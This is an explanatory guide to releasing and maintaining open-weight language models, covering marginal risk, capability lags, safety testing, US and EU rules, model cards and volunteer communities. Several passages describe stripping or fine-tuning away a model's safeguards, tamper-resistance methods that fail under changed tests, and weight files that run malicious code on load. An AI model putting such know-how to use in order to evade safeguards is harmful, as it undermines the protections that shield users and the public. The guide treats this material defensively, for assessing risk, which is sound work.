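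Price probably matters at least as much. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models always solved cost $15.17 each with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. Gillin (2026) reports in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* that the open-weight share of tokens passing through one company's service rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Much of that increase must have come before or soon after the June order, so the order can't explain all of it.

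### What a developer can't take back

A hosted provider can quickly fix a dangerous flaw in its model, but a developer that has published the weights can only offer a corrected version, which people who want the flaw will ignore. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from the technology industry in support of openness, acknowledges that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

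Releasing a model's weights also limits the provider's ability to monitor its use. A provider may notice that one account has asked for help with malware 500 times, but it can't see those requests when the model runs on a private machine. This makes it harder to learn how often people misuse open models, so a lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence that misuse is rare. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's safeguards, sometimes by accident.

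The letter's signatories answer that closed models aren't inherently safe, since people can steal them and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. That is a good argument for better security and outside testing of closed models, but a developer still can't undo a release. When the danger is unclear, this favours waiting, since the developer can publish later, although people who would have used the model lose its benefits in the meantime.

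### Marginal risk

An open model adds less harm than the total that people do with it, because some of them would have done the same harm by other means. Marginal risk is the part that the release adds:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose fraudsters send 1,000 convincing scam letters a month using closed chatbots and their own writing, and a new open model raises this to 1,020. The open model's marginal harm is the 20 extra letters, even if the fraudsters now use it to write all 1,020.

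In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a method for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists. An assessor identifies the threat, estimates the existing harm and defences, gathers evidence of what open models add, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainty. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open image generators had made much easier to produce.

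In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, applied similar reasoning in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for now, collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

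The method has a weakness when many developers use it in turn. If each new model adds 5% to the harm possible with the previous one, each increase looks minor, but after ten releases the possible harm is 63% higher. A developer therefore also needs a limit that stays the same from one release to the next.

A closed model may be just as good at hacking as an open one, but its provider can block requests and ban users. The fair comparison is therefore with what a criminal could actually get the closed model to do, which may be much less than it is capable of.

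### How far open models trail closed ones

The marginal risk depends partly on the lag between closed models gaining an ability and open models matching it. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on that index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier.

| What the tests measure | Lag | Published | Source |
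|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, in a combined ranking | 2 to 5 months | December 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| General ability, in Epoch AI's index | 4 months on average | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months | September 2026 | Mozilla |
| Hacking | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| Hacking | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |

Mozilla's figure comes from the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For closed models, this length doubles about every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

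2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

When the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open one should therefore manage a task of about seven hours. Mozilla found that the length of task open models can manage doubles every 3.9 months. If the trends for open and closed models both continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems optimistic, because Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag in general ability widened slightly between October 2025 and spring 2026.

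Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. Contamination could explain some of the difference, as could developers' habit of tuning for well-known tests. The gap also varies by subject. Open models are far behind in scientific work, but on one software engineering test the best closed model scored only 5 percentage points higher than the best open ones, according to 凤凰网.

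The hacking results matter most for safety. AISI gave models 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also ran simulated attacks on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in these attacks as a closed model from November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests, and a model may stall because of bad planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. The network also had no active defenders, so the results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company.

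AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, open models would have matched them between August and November. But AISI warned that the earlier lag couldn't be used to predict when open models would catch up. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin in a joint test by AISI and a US government institute.

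The marginal-risk method still works for 2026 models, but the 2024 conclusion about hacking looks out of date. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Closed models may well be able to do the same, but a provider could detect and stop a customer who tried. A short lag behind closed models therefore limits how new an open model's dangerous abilities are, but its release can still cause harm.

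### Tests and protections before release

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to test modified versions too, because others will change the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to create the most dangerous version of GPT-OSS 120B it could. The team used reinforcement learning to train the model on biology tasks with web browsing and on hacking challenges in a coding environment.

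Even after this training, GPT-OSS did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. GPT-OSS was slightly better at biology than other open models but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI went ahead with the release in August 2025.

This experiment applies marginal-risk reasoning and is probably the best public example for other developers. However, the result covers only two kinds of harm, one team's efforts and the tools of 2025. A better training method or better software around the model could make the same weights more dangerous later. The result is also weak evidence about newer models. Kimi K2.6 scored 11 points higher than GPT-OSS 120B on Epoch AI's index, a larger gap than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

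Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They used a list of terms to find documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, then used a classifier to decide which of those to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

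The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also withstood 10,000 steps of training, on 300 million tokens, meant to teach them the missing knowledge. That is more than ten times as much training as models with protections added after pre-training could withstand.

Despite this protection, the models could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the original training data, so the experiment doesn't show what a well-funded group could do. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that a model of DNA could regain some of the knowledge its makers had filtered out. Filtering is likely to work less well against hacking, because the same knowledge helps programmers write and repair ordinary software.

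Tamper-resistant training tries to protect a model that already has the knowledge. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeatedly simulated an attack on a copy of the model during training, then adjusted the original so that the attack would work less well:

minimise: average harm after simulated attacks + *λ* × loss on ordinary tasks

Here *λ* is the weight given to ordinary usefulness. The team reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile tuning. But training covers only the attacks its developers thought of. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the tests made some protections fail.

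So far, the evidence is stronger for filtering data before training, at least for biology. AISI suggests combining several methods, since none guarantees safety. Some developers seem to do much less. In the joint test, Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing effective to stop it from helping with attacks on software.

### The US debate in 2026

Kimi K3's launch in July made open weights a political issue in Washington. In *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, Uko (2026) reported renewed interest in a ban but pointed out that downloadable weights could make one almost impossible to enforce. According to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials also considered limits on government purchases and warnings about cybersecurity. The Commerce Department had looked at putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would require Americans to get a licence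 to use their technology.

By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed the industry's open letter of 24 July, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or tools to people who run open models, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome. Their best safety argument is that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. This is most convincing for small organisations that can't afford or obtain the leading closed models. Publishing the weights is less helpful to large companies that already have those stronger models.

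The administration then left open models out of its main safety measure. In June, President Trump had ordered a framework for testing advanced models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the resulting voluntary framework, which officials showed to companies on 4 August, covers only closed models and allows for a 30-day government review. It explicitly avoids restricting open models that are already public, which seems to exempt the Chinese releases that worry Washington most (Fortune, 2026). Officials told companies they were considering extending it to open models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

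The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill in Congress to encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Senate negotiators drafted a separate bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). That power would be useful against open weights only before they are published.

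Others argue for changing what American developers publish. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour, a legal protection for developers who meet set conditions. Both proposals take into account that a US ban on publishing weights would remove American models but leave Chinese ones available for download. Neither solves the problem of a model too dangerous for anyone to publish. Solving that would need agreement between countries.

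By November officials were considering a milder measure. *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, describes a plan to make companies such as Airbnb state publicly that they use Chinese models. At that point the government hadn't restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. Mozilla's summary that Washington "debated a ban and declined it" is still accurate in early December 2026, but the disclosure plan and the Senate draft could change the rules for builders.

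### How to decide

A base developer should begin before pre-training, because it can't filter the data afterwards:

1. Set fixed limits for the most dangerous abilities, such as hacking and biology, and remove hazardous documents from the training data where this does little damage to useful skills.
2. Test the finished model in its most dangerous plausible form, on secure machines and with the tools that attackers would have. Have an outside group check the work.
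3. Compare that version with the fixed limits, with the best open models, and with what people can get from closed models despite their safeguards.
4. Choose the form of access from the table below. If the results are unclear, use the first row, because hosted access leaves the other choices open.

| Result of the worst-case tests | Form of access |
|---|---|
| Above a fixed limit, or unclear | Hosted access, with tuning through a service if the provider can test every tuned model |
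| Below the limits, but clearly more dangerous than existing open models | Hosted access first, with early access for defenders, then new tests before any release of the weights |
| Below the limits and similar to existing open models | Open weights, with data and code where privacy and copyright allow |

In the middle case, a developer can give safety researchers gated access to the weights, but only if it could accept a leak. The waiting period should depend on how quickly defenders can act, not on a rival's launch date.

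The maker of a derivative has a smaller decision, since the base model is already public and keeping the derivative private won't change that. The main question is what the new training added:

1. If the training data teaches hacking, laboratory work or another dangerous skill, follow the base developer's procedure.
2. Otherwise, compare the derivative with its base on refusals and on any dangerous abilities that the training might have improved. Don't publish a version that fails.
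3. Check whether the model can reproduce private information from its training data. An adapter needs the same check, because it can memorise text too.
4. Publish the weights if people need to run or change the model themselves. If they only need its answers, hosting it may be enough.

The charity's model adds no dangerous skill, but its 5,000 training emails contain tenants' names, addresses and problems. The charity should keep that version on its own machines. If other housing charities want a copy, it can replace the personal details in the emails, train a second version from the original base model, repeat the safety and privacy tests, and publish the second version's weights instead.

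## Documenting a release and meeting legal duties

Another housing charity that downloads the published model needs to know where it came from, what went into it and where it fails. Most of this information belongs in the model card, the document on the model's page.

| Item | What the charity would publish |
|---|---|
| Parent | The base model's full name and exact revision, and whether it is the pretrained or instruction-tuned version |
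| Data | Where the 5,000 emails came from, how staff removed personal details, and the 250 safety examples in full |
| Training recipe | Method, learning rate, epochs, random seed, chat template and software versions |
| Test results | Scores for each published file and for the base model, with the number of questions and the intervals |
| Known failures | For example, wrong appeal deadlines, or weak replies in languages other than English |
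| Licence | The charity's own terms and those of every parent |
| Files | Weights in a safe format, and a checksum for each file |

The exact revision matters because a developer can replace the files on a page without changing the model's name. If someone later finds a fault in one revision, the card shows whether the charity's model started from it. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents. Anyone can recompute it to check whether a copy from another site matches the original.

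### Weight files that can run code

Some older weight files are dangerous to open. Many PyTorch models, often with names ending in `.bin`, `.pt` or `.ckpt`, use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of these instructions can call functions. Weight files normally use these calls to rebuild tables of numbers, but an attacker can include a call that runs a system command, for example to send the user's passwords to a stranger. The command runs while the file loads, before the model produces any output, so testing the model's answers would not detect it.

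Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, contains no instructions. A file consists of a header listing each table's name, shape, number format and position, followed by raw numbers. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, PyTorch by default blocks calls to functions outside an approved list when loading a file. Earlier versions offered this restriction as an option, but researchers found a way around it.

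A download can be unsafe even if its weights are in a safe format. Some models need custom Python code from the same page, and that code can do anything the user can. In 2024, a flaw in a popular Python package for running GGUF models let a chat template inside the model file run code. Anyone who has to use an old pickle file can reduce the risk by opening it on an isolated machine, saving the weights as safetensors and working from that copy.

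### What model cards contain in practice

Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of the 1.86 million models they studied. The median card had about 238 words, which is very little space for the items in the table. The average was higher, at 436 words, because a few cards are extremely long, including one with 2.8 million words.

Most of the missing cards belong to models with no recorded relatives. Nearly every model in a family tree has a card, but a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives have cards that contain the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appear in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not in those of merges or quantized models, so they probably come from training libraries that write a card when a run finishes.

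An automatically generated model card can be useful, since a program records the learning rate and software versions more reliably than a person does. But the program can't explain where the training data came from or which questions the model gets wrong, so a person has to write those parts. A card's length is only a rough measure of its quality, because a short card that links to a thorough one for the parent model may be enough.

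Developers don't rank documentation among their biggest problems. In a survey of 1,411 developers published by Mozilla, 17% named insufficient documentation or learning resources as a challenge with open models, while 27% named the cost of computing. However, developers can report only the gaps they notice, and a model card that doesn't mention contaminated training data looks complete to them.

### Degrees of disclosure

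A model either meets or fails the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which covers weights, code and information about the data. According to the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tested the definition found that Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia met it, while Llama 2 and Mixtral didn't. BLOOM and Falcon would probably have passed under different licences. These were trials of the definition, and the Initiative doesn't certify models.

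Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) explains that the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework has three tiers. The lowest covers the weights, the architecture and basic documentation. The middle tier adds code for training and testing, and the highest adds the training data and intermediate checkpoints. The tiers let a developer get credit for publishing its training code even if it can't publish its data. But a company can also advertise a place in the framework after releasing little more than the weights.

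Few prominent releases get near the top, and none of the sixteen that Mozilla checked in August 2026 included the data recipe that the Initiative requires. Mozilla's page confusingly lists the Initiative's ten criteria for ordinary software beside this result, and none of those criteria mentions training data.

AI World's *The new engines of Open Source AI* (2026) singles out Ai2 and Nvidia for publishing data and training recipes for their Olmo and Nemotron models. It reports that 145 accepted conference papers built on Nemotron and argues that weights alone rarely lead to so much research. However, Nvidia supports AI World's research programme. Qwen is also a strong counterexample, since most of the training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used it even though Alibaba withholds its pre-training data.

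The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), although both publish weights.

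The fall comes partly from stricter indicators and newly included companies with low scores, and partly from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing and energy used for its 2024 model but didn't do so in 2025. The scores also partly reflect how much companies cooperated with the index. Those that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, while the research team had to gather the information on DeepSeek and Alibaba itself.

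The most worrying result for builders is that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Without that information, builders can't tell how much of a base model's benchmark score comes from contamination.

### Whether training data has to be public

The most disputed part of the Initiative's definition lets developers withhold some training data. The kind of data determines what they must publish.

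| Kind of data | Example | What the developer has to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Wikipedia articles | The data itself |
| Public, but not free to share | News websites | Where to find it |
| Obtainable, possibly for a fee | A commercial archive | Where to get it |
| Unshareable | Tenants' emails | A detailed description |

The Open Source Initiative defends the exception mainly on grounds of privacy and copyright. A hospital can't publish its patients' records, so requiring all training data to be public would rule out open-source models trained on those records. The same would apply to Indigenous knowledge that a community doesn't want strangers to copy. All Things Open points out that EU copyright exceptions allow developers to train on protected works but not to redistribute them. Developers who had to publish all their training data would be limited to smaller datasets.

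The Initiative also argues that training data isn't the equivalent of source code. Volunteers who helped draft the definition considered the code for training and data processing more important for modifying a model than the data. An early draft, quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, required that a skilled person be able to recreate an equivalent system "using the same or similar data". By that standard, another hospital could recreate an equivalent system using its own patients' records.

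Critics reply that outsiders can't reproduce a model or check its security without the training data. The Initiative answers that requiring developers to release it would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, and that its own definition makes reproduction possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The privacy argument is convincing for data like the charity's emails. Copyright is a good reason not to republish a news article, but it doesn't justify hiding which websites a developer used, and the definition doesn't allow developers to hide them either. The critics' best argument is that people can inspect released data. Almost no one can afford to reproduce a large model, and two runs on the same data differ slightly anyway, but users found the test questions in Soofi S's training data by reading it. A written description probably wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the developers believed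 they had used only training questions.

The charity can follow the same reasoning on a small scale. It can publish the safety examples and the script that removed personal details, describe the emails, and let an outside researcher search them under a confidentiality agreement.

### Identifying a model's parent

A model card may name the wrong parent model or none at all. This matters if, for example, someone has relabelled a Gemma derivative with an MIT licence, or if a base model turns out to have a fault and its users need to find every model derived from it.

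With access to both sets of weights, a tester can use the order of the units inside each layer, which a fine-tune keeps from its parent but independently trained models don't share. The tester measures how well the two models match, then shuffles the units of one model many times and measures again:

*p* = (1 + number of shuffles that match at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)

If the original order beats all 99 shuffles, *p* is 0.01, meaning that unrelated models would produce a result this strong only 1% of the time. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues developed tests of this kind in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). They compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and identified every related pair.

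Someone can hide a model's origin from this simple test by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change its behaviour. Zhu and colleagues also built a test that withstands shuffling by first matching units according to how they respond to text. Unlike the simple test, it has no mathematical guarantee on its error rate.

If the suspected derivative is available only through a website, the tester has to compare outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) checks whether two models agree on the next token more often than unrelated models do. In trials on over 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, 90% to 95% of the derivatives it reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the true derivatives.

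Those rates would be worse when derivatives are rare. Suppose a test finds 85% of derivatives and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. If 50 of 1,000 uploads come from Gemma, about 82% of the flagged models will be real derivatives. If only five do, the figure falls to 30%. A match is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that someone broke a licence. The tests also can't show which model came first, and two fine-tunes of the same base will match each other.

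### EU duties for people who modify a model

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the person or organisation that puts the model on the EU market under their own name. Uploading a model for download can count as putting it on the market, and the duties also apply to providers outside the EU. Hugging Face doesn't become the provider by hosting the model. When many people build a model together, the provider is usually the project's coordinator, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free, so a hobbyist's upload may fall outside it.

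People who modify someone else's model become providers only if they significantly change its generality, its capabilities or the large-scale risks it poses. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For most language models, the computing is roughly:

operations = 6 × weights × training tokens

The 6 comes from about two operations per weight to process each token and four to work out the gradients. Suppose a builder tunes all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens, and the original developer trained it on 15 trillion:

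- **Tuning:** 6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations
- **Original training:** 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- **One third of the original:** 2.4 × 10²³ operations

The tuning uses 1/50,000 of the threshold compute. One H100 chip running at half its top speed would finish the tuning in under three hours but would take about 135,000 hours to reach the threshold. Both formulas use the same number of weights, so the builder can just compare the number of tuning tokens with the threshold, which here is 5 trillion tokens.

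If the original Llama was trained on 15 trillion tokens, even SEA-LION's 200 billion would be one twenty-fifth of the threshold. But if the builder doesn't know how much computing the original took and can't estimate it, the threshold for most models becomes a third of 10²³ operations, or 3.3 × 10²². SEA-LION's training took about 8.4 × 10²², which is well over that. A base developer can therefore spare the people who build on its model some legal duties by publishing its token count.

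The amount of computing used to modify a model is an imperfect measure of how much the model has changed. Qi and colleagues weakened Llama 2's refusals with a single pass through a small dataset, using a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train the original model. The Commission calls its one-third figure "indicative" and says each case needs its own assessment. It also leaves unclear how the figure applies to a merge, which takes almost no computing itself. Its guidelines include the parent models' training in a merged model's total, but don't specify whether a base shared by two parents counts twice.

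### The open-source exemption

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the duties. If someone becomes a provider by modifying a model, most of their remaining duties cover only the modification.

| Duty | Applies to open-source releases? | What a modifier has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the EU's AI Office | No | The changes |
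| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No | The changes |
| A representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | No | Same as for any provider |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | The added data |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | The added data |

To qualify, the provider has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It doesn't have to publish the data, so a weights-only model can count as open source under the Act but not under the Initiative's definition. The licence has to let anyone use, change and share the model. Under the European Commission's reading, a licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or sets a limit on the number of users, such as the one in Meta's Llama licence. Narrow restrictions to protect public safety are acceptable. A provider that charges for access loses the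 exemption, but it can sell optional support.

The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models also have to assess dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Someone who modifies such a model enough to become its provider takes on these duties too.

### The rules in December 2026

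The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. It can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

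A law that amended the Act in July 2026 doesn't seem to have changed what the Act requires of people who modify models. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amending law, lists eleven changes, none of them to the duties in the table. It also confirms that the rules for general-purpose models still apply.

The Commission's interpretation is less settled, because its guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes newer answers under which duties can depend on how much a model is modified and who controls the resulting system. A group near the threshold should read those answers before relying on the 2025 guidelines.

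If the charity's 5,000 examples average 500 tokens and it trains for two epochs, it uses 5 million tokens, one millionth of the threshold for the 8-billion-weight model. It should keep a one-page record of this calculation with the model card.

Separate rules cover AI systems, meaning products built on a model, such as a chatbot on the charity's website. Free and open-source systems are generally exempt, but Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the exemption does not cover prohibited uses, high-risk uses or systems with transparency duties. The charity would have to make clear to tenants that they are talking to a machine. If it used the model to decide, on behalf of a public authority, who qualifies for housing benefits, the high-risk rules would probably apply from 2 December 2027. Data protection law already applies to the emails, however small the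 model or the training run.

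## Keeping a model community going

Publishing a model creates more work. If the housing charity's model proves useful, other charities will ask for a smaller file, a Polish version and corrections to the appeal deadlines it gets wrong. The housing charity's staff have other duties, so most of these requests will go unanswered unless volunteers take them on.

### How volunteers divide the work

Nobody assigns tasks on the r/LocalLLaMA forum. Lee and colleagues found that joint work there often starts when someone posts something useful but incomplete. Others point out what is missing, and someone with the time or hardware supplies it.

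For example, one member posted a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM and explained the training method. Commenters asked for other sizes, but its creator couldn't afford to train larger ones. Several members then donated computing time, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights, and shared them in quantized formats.

Community members also work on gaps in the software. Updates to llama.cpp, a program for running models, kept breaking older model files, so members pushed for GGUF as a stable format. One of them also started KoboldCpp, a separate version of the program meant to change less often.

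Requests far outnumber offers, though. Of the comments the team classified, 87 suggested something for a future release, nine offered help, and five offered computing power or money. The study probably overstates how often someone fills a gap, because the team chose the most-discussed posts in 23 topics and would have missed posts about half-finished models that nobody answered.

The posts date from March 2023 to January 2025, and one researcher did all the coding. The sample's size is unclear. One passage gives 134 posts and 2,270 comments, another gives 124 posts and 14,813 comments, and a table of topics adds up to 132 posts. The larger comment count matches the reported average of 119.46 per post, so it probably includes every comment on the 124 posts, while the smaller count may include only those the researcher coded. The examples don't depend on these figures, but the counts are only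 a rough guide.

### Why people use open models

Members talked most often about building things and learning (284 coded remarks), compared with privacy (129) and censorship (34). One member used a model to support therapy patients and needed to keep what patients said off other companies' servers. Another member's prompts stopped working when a provider updated its model without warning, which can't happen with a downloaded copy.

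Members disagreed about the cost of running models at home. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens used $20 of electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online service. Another calculated that an Apple laptop would have to run a small model nonstop for six years to pay for itself. Both could be right, because the first figure excludes the cost of hardware. Running models at home is cheap mainly for people who already own a suitable machine and use it heavily.

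Some members wanted models without safety filters for horror stories or erotic role-play, and one compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They saw little danger in removing filters, arguing that criminals will exist with or without open models. That argument ignores marginal risk, the additional harm that open models could make possible.

Members named obstacles including confusing installation, weak support for languages such as Finnish, and hardware that can't handle long documents. Professional users reported related problems in Mozilla's developer survey, where 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models, 24% named maintenance and updates, 22% named a lack of specialised support, and 17% said the models weren't good enough. A hobbyist gains privacy by running a model at home, but a company that runs its own model has to secure the system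 and prove that it meets the rules, which a hosted provider often does for its customers.

### Contributors move on

Most published models never attract a community. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) covers 1.12 million models from Hugging Face, only 8.5% of which had comments or proposed changes. Activity on a model lasted about 43 days on average and involved about two people. Larger communities usually declined more steeply than smaller ones.

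People stayed on the platform but moved to newer models. Choksi and colleagues show this with models for MLX, Apple's machine-learning software, where activity shifted from one release to the next. The platform as a whole had almost nine times as many comments in the last three months of the data as in the first three.

The 43-day average is probably too low. The data end on 10 December 2024, so a model released that November had less than six weeks to gather comments, and the number of releases was growing quickly. Silence can also mean that a model works, since many comments came from people who couldn't get one to run. And some communities talk mainly on Discord or Reddit, which the study didn't cover.

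Choksi and colleagues argue that this turnover weakens governance, because shared rules and accountability depend on people staying. In software, contributors who dislike a maintainer's decisions can copy the code and continue on their own, which gives maintainers a reason to listen. Model maintainers have little reason to fear this, because most users will have switched to a newer model before the breakaway group gets organised.

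The evidence for weak governance is thinner than the evidence for turnover because it comes from reading the discussions of about ten long-lived communities. On Llama 3's page, many people complained that Meta had refused them access. On the page for OpenAI's speech model Whisper, a single Hugging Face employee wrote 29% of the comments. Geneformer, a model of gene activity, was the exception. Its maintainer answered requests for code and data, and outsiders contributed substantial technical changes. It was the only model in the group with both an unrestricted licence and an open training process. That openness may have helped, but its specialised scientific users may have helped too.

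### Who decides and who pays

Linåker and colleagues interviewed developers from organisations that outlive any one model. They found five kinds of project.

| Project type | Example | Who decides | Main resources | What outsiders can change before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Meta's Llama | Company staff | The company | Very little |
| Research institute | AI Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute | Government money and partners | Mostly what a contract allows |
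| Group of institutes | OpenGPT-X in Germany | Partners, under a joint agreement | A government grant | Very little, unless they join as partners |
| Volunteers with a non-profit | EleutherAI | A core team for the main tools, volunteers for their own projects | Partners' computing and volunteers' time | Code, tests and side projects |
| Volunteers with a company | BigScience, which made the BLOOM model | Working groups, with the final say at Hugging Face | A French public supercomputer and Hugging Face staff | Data, design and experiments |

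The two studies may seem to conflict because Choksi and colleagues followed the pages of individual models, while Linåker and colleagues chose mature projects, many with paid staff. The latter's interviews therefore provide little evidence about projects that failed, or about how contributors saw the people in charge.

Both studies found that outsiders rarely change the model itself. SpeakLeash, which makes the Polish model Bielik, has over 3,500 members on its chat server, about 100 of them active. A small internal team does most of the training, and the SpeakLeash interviewee thought that involving 300 people would be inefficient. The wider community helps in other ways, such as by giving over 60,000 answers to a survey on toxic language.

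### Rules to agree early

If five housing charities decide to maintain the model together, they could give two or three maintainers the final say or decide everything by committee. Maintainers can act quickly and keep the project consistent, which is why EleutherAI's core team controls the tools that thousands of people rely on. A committee lets every charity take part in decisions, but an EleutherAI interviewee recalled BigScience's committees as slow and prone to compromise. The charities could let the maintainers handle ordinary releases and vote together on matters that affect all tenants, such as which requests the model refuses.

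Contribution rules can depend on the material. AI Singapore signs agreements for most outside contributions, which takes time but records what each partner may supply. Such agreements suit tenants' emails, but a corrected deadline or a new test question needs only a public form and one reviewer, and requiring a contract would discourage most people from contributing.

Volunteers cost little, but they may leave when their jobs or lives change. Masakhane, a network that builds language technology for African languages, hired a community manager after losing volunteers this way. Grants can pay for such posts, but only until the grant ends. A company may pay for longer, although its priorities can change, as InstructLab's contributors found when the project became a toolkit.

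Donated computing makes sense for large training runs. OpenGPT-X's Teuken-7B took 800,000 GPU hours, which would cost $1.6 million at $2 an hour. Public computing centres sometimes offer time because they want to test new machines, and Google gave Norway's national library computing credits on condition that it published its research. The charities should pay for their own computing, because retraining an adapter on 5,000 emails costs a few dollars at most and may be urgent.

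Contributors want different things in return for their work. An academic may need a citation, while a caseworker who checks replies in the evenings may prefer to be paid. Masakhane's interviewee recommends asking contributors what they want. Payment lets people take part who can't afford to volunteer, but it can reward quantity over quality, so reviewers should check work before the project pays for it.

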